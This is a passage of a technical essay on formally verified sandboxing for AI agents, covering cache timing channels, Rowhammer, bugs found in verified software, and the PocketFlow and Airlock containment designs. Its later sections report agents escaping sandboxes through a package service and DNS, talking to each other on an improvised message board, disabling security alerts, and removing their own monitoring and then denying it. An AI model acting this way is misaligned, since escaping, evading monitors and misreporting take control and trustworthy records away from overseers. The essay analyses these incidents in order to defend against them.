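Sison points out that timing still leaks information from the program back to the agent. When the program reads from the page, it changes which parts of the page are in the cache. This changes how long the agent's next accesses to those parts take, so the agent can learn which parts the program read. If the program's choice of what to read depends on its confidential data, some of that data leaks. Letting the program wipe the page after use doesn't help, because the writes affect the timing too.

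A student in Sison's group, Varun Sethu, evaluated several remedies on seL4 in 2025:

- The kernel can copy each message between two private pages, which is slow.
- The operator can reserve some colours for shared pages, which wastes cache and memory.
- The kernel can try to push the shared page out of the cache by loading other data. This still leaks, and nobody could verify it without a model of how the cache chooses what to replace.

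The team has turned to an experimental RISC-V system that lets the kernel divide the shared cache and clear one part at a time. Verifying one-way communication comes after the proofs for guests that never communicate.

In the seL4 layout described earlier, the page that carries an agent's requests to the checker is also shared memory. The checker already sends replies, so some information flows back to the agent by design. The operator can inspect those replies but not the delays.

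### Giving each agent its own cores or its own machine

An operator can avoid most of this machinery by giving each agent its own cores. Those cores hold no other agent's traces, so the kernel doesn't need to reset them until the agent finishes. The agents still share the large cache and the connection to memory. Researchers have stolen encryption keys across cores through a shared cache, so the operator needs to colour that cache as well.

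The connection to memory is harder to divide. If one agent uses it heavily, other agents' memory accesses slow down. Ge and colleagues know of no practical side channel through this connection, but two cooperating agents could use the slowdown to signal to each other. Some Intel processors can limit how much of the connection each core uses, but the limits are approximate, so they don't close the channel. To prevent covert channels on existing hardware, Ge and colleagues assume that only one security domain runs at any moment, even on a machine with many cores.

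| Arrangement | State inside the core | Shared cache | Connection to memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns on the same cores, no time protection | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks if agents run at the same time | None |
| Own cores | Closed | Leaks | Leaks to a cooperating agent | Idle cores |
| Own cores and coloured cache | Closed | Closed | Leaks to a cooperating agent | Idle cores, fixed shares of cache and memory |
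| Full time protection, one agent at a time | Closed if the hardware has a complete reset | Closed | Closed | All other agents wait |
| Own machine | Closed | Closed | Closed | A whole machine per agent |

Reserving cores is especially wasteful for agents, because an agent's sandbox is idle while the language model generates the next command. Suppose an agent uses a core 5% of the time. A 64-core server running at half its capacity could serve 640 such agents if they shared cores, but only 64 if each had its own, so the operator would need ten times as many servers. Giving each agent a whole 64-core server would take 640 times as many, though smaller machines would reduce the waste. Ge and colleagues observe that cloud companies depend on keeping their hardware busy and would not accept a ban on sharing processors.

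Agents that work on the same task for the same customer, with the same data and network access, have few secrets from each other and can share a machine. Operators can then reserve separate machines for agents that hold valuable keys or must not communicate. For these agents, separate machines are a better choice today than time protection, because they don't require new processors or depend on an unfinished proof. The machines must not share a storage server or other service whose delays could carry the same signals.

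### Rowhammer

A separate machine also limits the damage from Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the data in neighbouring cells. Unlike a timing leak, Rowhammer could let a guest alter data, even the second-stage page tables that keep guests apart.

In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Manufacturers have since added protections, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google bypassed them on all 15 recent modules they tested from one large manufacturer.

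Proofs about isolation layers all assume that Rowhammer doesn't happen, and time protection doesn't prevent it. Colouring separates guests within the cache, but their data may still occupy neighbouring rows of the memory chip. Operators can make an attack harder by buying memory that corrects small errors, refreshing it more often or leaving unused rows between guests. If an agent running alone on a machine succeeded anyway, it could corrupt the isolation layer and take over that machine, but no other agent's memory would be there.

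## Bugs found in verified software

Every proof described so far depends on assumptions, for instance about the processor, the devices or the system's configuration. How often these assumptions fail is an empirical question. Researchers who searched verified software for bugs have found them, nearly always outside the code that the proofs cover. Professional attackers have tried and failed to break into aircraft that run verified software.

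### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when a server crashes or the network loses messages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar is a database with a weaker guarantee: anyone who can see an effect, such as a reply to a message, can also see its cause.

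The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and specifications, listed what each system assumed about its surroundings, and wrote tests for those assumptions. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

They found 16 bugs:

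| Location | Bugs | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, network communication | 5 | Messages arrived in pieces, twice or not at all |
| Shim layer, disk operations | 3 | A crash or temporary error interrupted the work |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A message or list outgrew the space for it |
| Specification | 2 | The stated property was weaker than users would expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | The prover stopped or never started |

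The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its eleven bugs made servers crash or hang. In one case, Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Suppose a client asks to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice. The counter should go up by 1, and IronFleet's code ensured this. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the proof still passed, so a programmer who broke it by accident would have had no warning. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include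 this property.

The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet came with a prover that could not start, because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The build tool read only the first message about the result and missed the next, which reported that the prover had failed. It therefore accepted every program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The team found the critical tool bugs in the software around the prover and none in the part that does the reasoning.

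Fonseca and colleagues also found no errors in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to program. In one year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, they counted 555 bugs, including 12 protocol bugs, with at least one of these in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because most of the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users and features. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still informative, since the team looked for them specifically. The team attributes it to redundancy, because a verified component can violate its proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake in the specification or the tools hides it.

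One crash started inside verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran a verified function to list the missing entries. The function called itself once per entry until it used up the stack, the memory reserved for function calls. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. seL4 avoids this failure because, as Heiser notes, the kernel's own stack has a strict bound.

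### How a true theorem can mislead

In *BP* (2018), Murray and van Oorschot point out that a proof about a model of a system does not establish that the real system is secure. An attack such as Rowhammer can therefore succeed without making the theorem false. A true theorem can mislead if the specification is wrong, an assumption is false, nobody stated a property that matters, or someone changed the system after the proof.

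Mistakes in a specification are hard to spot because few people can read one, and an operator choosing a sandbox will rarely put in the time needed to understand it. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

Murray and van Oorschot divide assumptions into three kinds:

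- Environmental assumptions concern configuration and deployment, which the operator can control.
- Attack-model expectations concern what an attacker can do, for example that it cannot measure time.
- Domain hypotheses concern matters outside anyone's control at deployment, such as whether the hardware follows its specification.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) see a moral hazard in attack-model expectations, because verifiers can make a difficult proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. Environmental assumptions are easier to deal with, but meeting them can be burdensome. seL4's confidentiality proof, as they describe it, assumes that the kernel's mechanism for delivering device interrupts is off, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for new events. The network driver in the seL4 layout described earlier receives interrupts, so an operator who built it that way could not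 rely on this proof, even if the kernel still kept the components' memory separate.

Changing software after it has been verified is dangerous if nobody repeats the proof, as with the WebAssembly compiler flaw of April 2026. Repeating it can take a lot of work, since one changed line of code may invalidate large parts of the argument. The proved version can also differ from the real one from the start. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. Two researchers added an extra message to the protocol so that they could analyse it with standard methods. Their theorem applies to the modified protocol and doesn't show whether the original was secure.

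### The Wi-Fi handshake

The best-known case of a missing property concerns Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005. In slides titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) explains that "secure" meant that the key stays secret. No one published an attack on the handshake for more than a decade.

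Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Wi-Fi encryption combines the key with a packet number, which must not repeat while the key stays the same. Reinstalling the key resets the number, so the device encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), this helps attackers decrypt and forge traffic.

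The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem remains true, but it doesn't cover how often a device may install the key. Researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure, but no one had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together.

A verified sandbox would have similar interfaces between separately verified components. One team might prove the kernel correct, another the network driver and a third the program that checks an agent's requests. Someone would then have to prove that each component provides exactly what the others assume. This proof is missing for seL4 and the Ethernet driver that the Galois team verified.

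### Flaws in seL4

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. If that code had contained ten bugs, the low end of Heiser's estimate for its size, and each had a one-in-three chance of being found since then, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. The developers also run hundreds of tests for every change, including tests of verified code to check that the specification describes what they intended. They have found bugs in versions without a proof, such as the multicore version, though fewer than is usual for software.

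This is strong evidence that the proof works, if the developers' count is complete. But a count of defects "in verified code" leaves out some flaws that matter to users. In November 2012, a team completed a proof that seL4 prevents unauthorised flows of information, except through timing. They warned that the kernel might fail to clear a processor register that it never reads, which would let one program use the register to pass data to another. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month of the team writing this warning, Anna Lyons discovered such a channel on the Arm platform for which seL4 was then verified.

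The processor kept some state for instructions that coordinate access to shared memory, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs. The hardware model omitted this state because the kernel never used it. The code therefore matched its specification, and the theorem was true of the model, but two supposedly isolated programs could have signalled to each other. Members of the team later used a more complete model of Arm's instruction set to check for similar state.

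In July 2026, seL4's developers fixed a similar flaw, a register leak between Arm guests. In both cases, the kernel failed to clear or replace processor state. New processor features can add more such state, so an operator who moves a verified kernel to new hardware needs to recheck the hardware model, even if the kernel's code stays the same.

### The attacks on HACMS aircraft

The Boeing helicopter test described earlier was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA research programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programme used several vehicles, including the helicopter and a small quadcopter. Before the researchers changed anything, a Red Team of professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the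 quadcopter in flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the helicopter's original software lasted less than an hour.

The researchers then improved the vehicles in three 18-month phases, and the Red Team attacked them again after each one. After the first phase, the Red Team had another six weeks and full access to the quadcopter's source code, but it could not break in by radio. In later tests, including the one on the helicopter, it started from inside the aircraft. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team started in the helicopter's camera software and could not break out of it during a flight with two test pilots on board.

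The Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed, according to its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. The team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

In August 2021, DARPA let visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference, attack the quadcopter. According to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, they could break into the camera software, which ran in a virtual machine, but nobody managed to take over the drone. In a video at the same event, attackers used the camera to hijack a conventional quadcopter. They overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it to their own base.

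These results have several limits. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not allow the Red Team to attack it. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, so its safety depended on the seL4 computer that separated it from the outside world. Most of the tool that generated each aircraft's software from its design was also unverified. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" leaves out all of these conditions.

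HACMS also excluded misuse of valid commands. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, and they had no simple defence against an attacker who steals that user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that current protocols between drones and their ground stations also do not account for misuse by an adversary or an unskilled pilot.

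It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The researchers added authentication, rewrote most of the quadcopter's code in a language that prevents many memory errors, and divided the software into isolated parts. Any of these changes would have stopped some of the original attacks, and the programme did not test the same design on an unverified kernel. The Red Team also reported problems during development so that the researchers could fix them. That is a good way to build a secure aircraft, but it makes the final test less independent.

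### Which bugs disappear and which remain

HACMS provides only seven attempts, even if the DEF CON challenge and the Red Team's assessments of both aircraft after each of the three phases all count as independent. Seven failures are weak evidence against rare successes. If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, all seven would still fail almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%). A 10% chance of escape would be far too high for a service that runs thousands of agents. The DEF CON result is especially hard to interpret because Air Force Magazine does not report how many people tried or for how long.

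The study of distributed systems is also small, covering three prototypes and 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the prover, so they may have missed other kinds of failure.

Coding errors that violate a proved property were absent from the protocols that Fonseca and colleagues searched, from the verified aircraft components, and, by its developers' count, from seL4's verified code. Random tests of C compilers also found no such errors in the proved stages of CompCert. These errors include memory corruption and faulty bounds checks, which attackers often use to escape from ordinary sandboxes. Their absence is largely due to the proofs, because similar unverified software keeps having such errors.

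The remaining bugs are mostly in the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system. In a kernel, this is the assembly code, the startup code and the code that handles the processor's hidden state. The program that checks an agent's requests has more of this connecting code, because it has to read messages from an unreliable network and perhaps store data on a disk. It is therefore more like Verdi than seL4, and it could crash or misread a request even if its main logic is proved correct.

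Developers can test these edges without retesting the whole system. In the distributed systems, the code and specifications at these edges usually came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One test checks whether the verification tools reject a program known to be wrong, and would have exposed the prover that never started.

Developers can also look for gaps in the specification by deliberately breaking the code. In a hypervisor, for example, they could delete the line that erases a page of memory before another guest receives it, then run the proof again. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require the page to be erased, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one agent's leftover data is hidden from the next.

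## The connections a useful sandbox must leave open

Even if every proof is correct and every assumption holds, an isolation layer only confines an agent to the connections that someone has granted it. The agent could escape through one of those connections, but it can't do much work without any, because most tasks need software packages, files, passwords or a network.

Personal assistants need especially many connections. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and three similar systems. These agents need the user's account credentials, local files, third-party plug-ins and keys for the language model. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and safe use required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. In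 all four systems, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed outside input, so an attacker who took over the input-processing code could bypass the file access controls.

### What stands behind a connection

Let an arrow X → Y mean that X can send requests to Y. A verified kernel can guarantee that an agent has only the arrows its operator granted. But Y has arrows of its own, and a flaw in Y may let the agent use them. In the worst case, where every service along the way is flawed, the agent can reach every Z for which there is a chain

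agent → Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Z

An operator might give an agent only one connection, to a service that supplies software packages. The service needs internet access to download those packages. As long as the service works correctly, the agent gets only packages. But if a flaw lets the agent choose what the service fetches, the agent can reach the internet through the service, even though the operator never gave it internet access.

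A shared service can also connect agents to one another. If agent A can store something in the service and agent B can read it, they can exchange messages. Noninterference doesn't rule this out, because both steps use permitted flows.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests exploited flaws in a package service that their sandboxes could use, and through it they reached each other, the internet and other companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand. It had also rebuilt the package service in early July after an outage, and the agents found new ways through it within days.

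The agents had a reason to keep looking, since the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that can't finish its task legitimately may try every connection it has, so an operator can't assume a flaw will stay hidden just because ordinary users never run into it.

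### Which failures a verified kernel would have prevented

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI model escaped again despite the upgrades OpenAI had made after July, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that the model gained limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up website addresses.

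SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, tests whether language models can break out of containers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that agents can escape by exploiting misconfigurations and implementation bugs. The result shows what models can do with a weak container, but does not measure how often they would escape from a well-configured one. OpenAI also had teams of agents attack copies of its infrastructure. In an announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), the company reports that these agents found ways out of virtual machines, as well as channels through shared hardware.

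| Failure | Where the boundary failed | Would a verified kernel have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Flaws in a permitted package service | No |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Configuration | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Configuration of a DNS service | No |
| SandboxEscapeBench | Misconfigured containers and implementation bugs | Only the bugs, where a proof covers the code |
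| Virtual machine escapes in OpenAI's tests | Software that isolates the virtual machines | Yes, where a proof covers the code |

A kernel proof takes the configuration as given. With capDL, developers can show that a running seL4 system matches its description, but not that a particular connection belongs in that description. Late in the July incident, the agents also gained administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. An administrator can usually grant new connections, and even a perfect hypervisor would allow them.

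A verified kernel would not have prevented any of the three real incidents, but it is still useful. Three cases are a small sample, and an agent has little reason to attack the isolation layer while an easier route is open. As operators close the easier routes, flaws in the isolation layer will matter more, and OpenAI's tests suggest that capable agents can find them.

### Proving the program that handles requests

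The other place to apply a proof is the mediating layer, the software that checks an agent's requests and carries them out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) did this for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that turns a language model's output into actions. They know of no earlier proof of this kind for an agent framework.

Their theorem concerns boundary events. A boundary event is an entry in the mathematical model that represents one effect on the outside world, such as reading a certain file or calling a certain tool. At each step, the layer is in some state s, receives an action a from the language model, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. If the layer rejects the action, e is a special event that stands for no effect. A policy is a condition

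Π(s, a, e, s′)

and the theorem states that it holds at every step, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The policy for PocketFlow has three rules:

- the agent may read only files whose paths are in its workspace;
- it may call only tools on an approved list;
- it may take only a set number of steps.

The proof holds for any language model because it assumes almost nothing about the model. Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and represented the model as a procedure with no body. They specified only that the procedure returns an action of the right type, so the prover has to show that the policy holds whatever the action is. The theorem therefore covers any sequence of actions, whether it comes from a weak model, a very capable one or a random number generator.

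The rest of the argument uses refinement, as in seL4. Moon and Varshney first proved that an abstract version of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then proved that each step of a more detailed version matches an abstract step that has the same action and a corresponding event. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, which an operator can run.

### An example: writing files in one directory

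PocketFlow's file rule covers only reading, but a rule for writing can have the same form. Suppose an agent may write only in the directory /work/. An action Write(p, c) asks the layer to write content c to path p. The layer does the following:

- if p begins with "/work/", it writes the file and produces the event Wrote(p, c);
- otherwise, it writes nothing and produces the event NoEffect.

The policy is that the path in every Wrote event begins with "/work/". For an action that isn't a Write, the layer produces no Wrote event, so the policy holds. For a Write whose path begins with "/work/", the event satisfies the policy. For a Write with any other path, the event is NoEffect, which also satisfies it. These cases cover every action, so the policy holds at each step and therefore for any sequence of steps, whatever the agent's goals.

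The theorem is about the text of the path, though, and the operator cares about where the file ends up. A path can begin with the right text and still lead elsewhere, because file systems have ways to step back out of a directory or to link one location to another. PocketFlow's rule for reading also tests only how the path begins. A better policy would require

location(p) ∈ D

where location(p) is the place the operating system will actually use and D is the set of places in /work/. But the operating system determines location(p), and the answer can change between the check and the write if another program alters a link. The proof would then need a model of the file system.

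Even with this improvement, the policy can't prevent a permitted write from doing harm, for example when the file is a program with a hidden flaw. A policy can restrict a file's location, size or even exact contents, but no one knows how to write a general formula that separates harmful programs from useful ones. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness and non-deception.

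The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if the approved tools include a shell that runs any command, the theorem proves only that the agent called an approved tool and doesn't limit what the command does. The theorem therefore offers little protection by itself for coding agents, whose main tool is a shell.

### What containment verification assumes

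The central assumption is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity". It fails, for example, if the agent can run its own Python code with direct network access. They recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath for such cases.

A verified kernel could better support this assumption. In the seL4 layout described earlier, the kernel's proof would show that the agent can get out only through the checker or any channels the model omits, and a proof like PocketFlow's would show that the checker follows its rules. No one appears to have combined the two proofs for an AI agent.

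Operators also have to trust the policy, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the language model's text into actions. The theorem covers a mathematical model of the framework, not the Python runtime or the operating system. When Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program with permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

They also had language models write most of the specification and proof. This calls for caution because, in a test with a second application, the generated rule about approved tools applied to a list that was always empty. The rule was true but restricted nothing, and the specification still passed all three automatic quality checks.

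Moon and Varshney rank their approach above sandboxing because ordinary sandboxes have only been tested, while their theorem covers every possible action. The comparison is fair for Docker and Firecracker but not for seL4, whose theorems cover every program that could run on it. PocketFlow is also tiny, with only four kinds of action in its interface, and we don't yet know whether the method works for frameworks with dozens.

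### Airlock: policy and logs in a separate virtual machine

A correct policy does not help if the agent can switch it off. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that in early October 2026, during ordinary programming tasks at OpenAI, one agent disabled alerts to the security team and another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI found that both agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards.

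Airlock, a prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft, keeps the safeguards out of the agent's reach by giving each agent two confidential virtual machines, which the hardware protects from each other and from the host. One contains the agent, its tools and a complete Linux system. The other, the Airlock machine, contains the policy, passwords and logs. The agent's machine can communicate with the outside only through two devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both.

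When the agent opens a connection, the Airlock machine checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy. If the policy allows the connection, the machine makes it through its own network card. The agent has only fake passwords, which the machine replaces with real ones in requests to approved addresses. A second policy governs files. The machine works out where each path leads and doesn't follow links out of the agent's directory, which a rule that checks only the path's text could miss.

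Even if the agent takes over its own Linux kernel, it still has only these two devices. The design resembles the seL4 layout with a separate checker, but it relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture instead of a verified kernel.

The logs have extra protection in case the Airlock machine itself is compromised. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it. In simplified form,

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

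where rₙ is the nth record and H is a function for which no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. The Airlock machine regularly sends records and fingerprints to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never alters old ones, so anyone can detect the change. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record. File accesses don't wait, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock machine could still erase the last few seconds of those.

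### What Airlock trusts and how fast it runs

Airlock has no machine-checked proof. Abdollahi and colleagues give an informal security argument that assumes the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine work correctly. The firmware includes their modified version of the module that controls the virtual machines' memory.

The paper describes the trusted computing base as small, but it still includes a Linux kernel, because the design replaces the host's Linux with the Airlock machine's own. By default, this kernel directly handles network data that the agent's machine places in shared memory, so a flaw in that handling could let the agent take over the Airlock machine, which holds the passwords. The component that applies the file policy is only 552 lines long, which makes it a plausible candidate for a proof, but the proof would still depend on the kernel beneath it.

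The measurements concern speed. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm feature was available, so the team used a development board that imitates it in software. They ran 12 tasks six times each with and without Airlock:

| Setup | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Agent and safeguards in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock, without the outside ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock, with the outside ledger | 95.0 seconds |

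The first step adds about 7% and the ledger another 4%. Local work slowed by 33%, but the agents spend over 70% of the total time waiting for the language model, which hides most of the slowdown. Agents that move a lot of data would slow more, because network throughput between the two machines was 51% to 70% lower than between two programs in one machine. The team didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct, and times on real hardware may differ.

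Airlock would probably not have prevented the July incident, because the package service was an approved destination and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of approved services from their guarantees. A stricter policy on request types might have blocked some of the steps. Airlock's clearer advantage is that it would have given investigators a record of each new connection, and the agents couldn't have altered that record.

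### Training without the internet

An operator can also remove a connection. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. According to Diario TI, most evaluations are offline too. OpenAI built an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages that models can search and browse. ETV Bharat reports that the agents keep their browsers and coding tools and may communicate only with approved agents. Clubic reports that Anthropic had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

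This prevents an agent from misusing websites by making them unreachable, but only if the separation is built correctly. According to OpenAI's statement, the September incident began inside the offline world, and the faulty DNS configuration provided the way out. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes but failed to stop the run automatically as intended, and a person ended it about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and limited which addresses the agents can look up. In later tests, its own attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without alerting the monitors. Outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

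The system is also not completely cut off, because OpenAI's researchers have to run and monitor experiments from elsewhere. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that complete physical separation would practically require research teams to live inside the data centres. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), said isolation is also hard because thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the same engineer considered the problem solvable.

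In August, before the offline policy, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September incident then stopped its most advanced training until 1 October. OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost.

The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. A saved copy of the web is never complete or fully up to date, and an agent can't use it to book a real flight or report a fault to a software developer, though OpenAI maintains that training and most testing don't need the live internet. An incomplete copy can also create a security problem. In the September incident, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and it looked for a way out only after the search tool it had been given returned nothing useful. Operators of offline systems therefore need to check that agents can complete their tasks with what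 is inside the sandbox, or train agents to stop when they can't. OpenAI reports that it is working on such training.

Agents that customers use will often need live services, so their operators can't copy this policy in full, but they can apply it to one connection at a time. For packages, an operator could save a collection of approved versions on storage that agents can only read. The package service would then need no internet connection, and agents couldn't use it to leave each other messages. This would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents used in July. But agents couldn't use packages missing from the collection, and would get security fixes only when someone updated it.

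## What the proofs cost and how language models change the cost

Until recently, experts wrote nearly all proofs about systems software by hand. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook and colleagues) cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems, in which the largest efforts covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code and took dedicated specialists several person-years. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports on an MIT project in which language-model agents wrote the proof for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days. People still had to decide what to prove and how to organise the argument.

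### Lines of proof per line of code

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Effort | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | 8,500 | 200,000 | 24 | 11 person-years | Isabelle/HOL |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | 3 person-years | Coq |
| SeKVM's core | 3,800 | 24,000 | 6 | 2 person-years | Coq |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 | – | Automated provers |
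| Nitro Isolation Engine, December 2025 | – | 260,000 | – | – | Isabelle/HOL |
| Nitro Isolation Engine, 2026 | – | 330,000 | – | – | Isabelle/HOL |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,266,274 | 190 | 2 people, 102 days | Rocq, the new name of Coq |

The seL4 figures come from Heiser, and the effort figures for SeKVM and CertiKOS come from Li and colleagues. The proof sizes for SeKVM, CertiKOS and Ironclad come from the microkerneldude post on benchmarking. Neither Mulligan nor the ITP 2026 abstract by Becker, Chong and colleagues gives the size of Amazon's engine or the effort behind its proofs, so its ratio can't be calculated.

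The ratios are only loosely comparable. Line counts differ even for the same project. The microkerneldude post gives 165,000 lines for seL4's proof, which would lower its ratio to 19. Some totals also include a lot of text that isn't proof. According to NWQuantum, descriptions of the processor, the code and the desired properties take up much of the Nitro engine's quarter of a million lines. The theorems differ too, since the xv6 proof is about individual machine instructions and SeKVM's is about C and assembly code.

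A proof's length also depends on its style. The agents that wrote the xv6 proof spelled out steps that a human expert would have left to an automatic search, because the longer version checks faster. An agent later translated the work into Lean, another proof assistant, and the result was about half the size.

A proof also keeps growing after the first theorem. As the seL4 team has proved more properties and covered more processors, the proofs have grown to well over a million lines for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, or roughly 90 lines of proof per line of code.

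Effort is a better measure of cost, but it has similar problems. seL4's 11 person-years exclude the work on reusable tools that the team built first. The 102 days for xv6 include building the framework. For two people, that is at most 0.6 person-years, about a twentieth of seL4's figure. But the xv6 team did not prove confidentiality, and it could use a ready-made processor model and decades of research that seL4's developers didn't have.

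### Interactive proof and automated verifiers

An interactive proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL or Rocq displays the statement still to be proved, and a person enters a command that simplifies it, splits it into cases or applies a known lemma. The person repeats this until nothing is left to prove. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4 that experts prove with three commands. The commands are short, but the expert has to know which of the project's many lemmas to use.

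An automated verifier does more of this searching itself. With Verus, a verifier for Rust, programmers write the specification next to the code. Verus turns each function into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. For the repaired memory check, the solver would look for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

- length ≤ N;
- start ≤ N − length;
- start + length > N.

The second condition contradicts the third, so no such numbers exist, and the function never accepts a transfer outside the guest's memory. If such numbers did exist, they would be an example of the bug.

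Solvers handle this kind of arithmetic well. They often need help with loops or with claims about every page in a table, so the programmer adds intermediate statements as hints. In *Verus*, Lattuada and colleagues (2023) verified a reader-writer lock, which lets several threads read shared data at once but only one change it. The lock has 145 lines of code, 200 of specification and 80 of proof, or about two lines of specification and proof for each line of code. Verus checks it in 4.4 seconds.

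The work of verifying a kernel can't be estimated from a small example, because many kernel invariants span the whole system. But developers have also used Verus to verify kernels, including Atmosphere, a Rust microkernel that Chen, Li and colleagues presented in 2025. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mention Atmosphere among earlier verified systems and point out that nearly all such proofs rely on a simplified model of the machine, for example one without the hardware that walks page tables.

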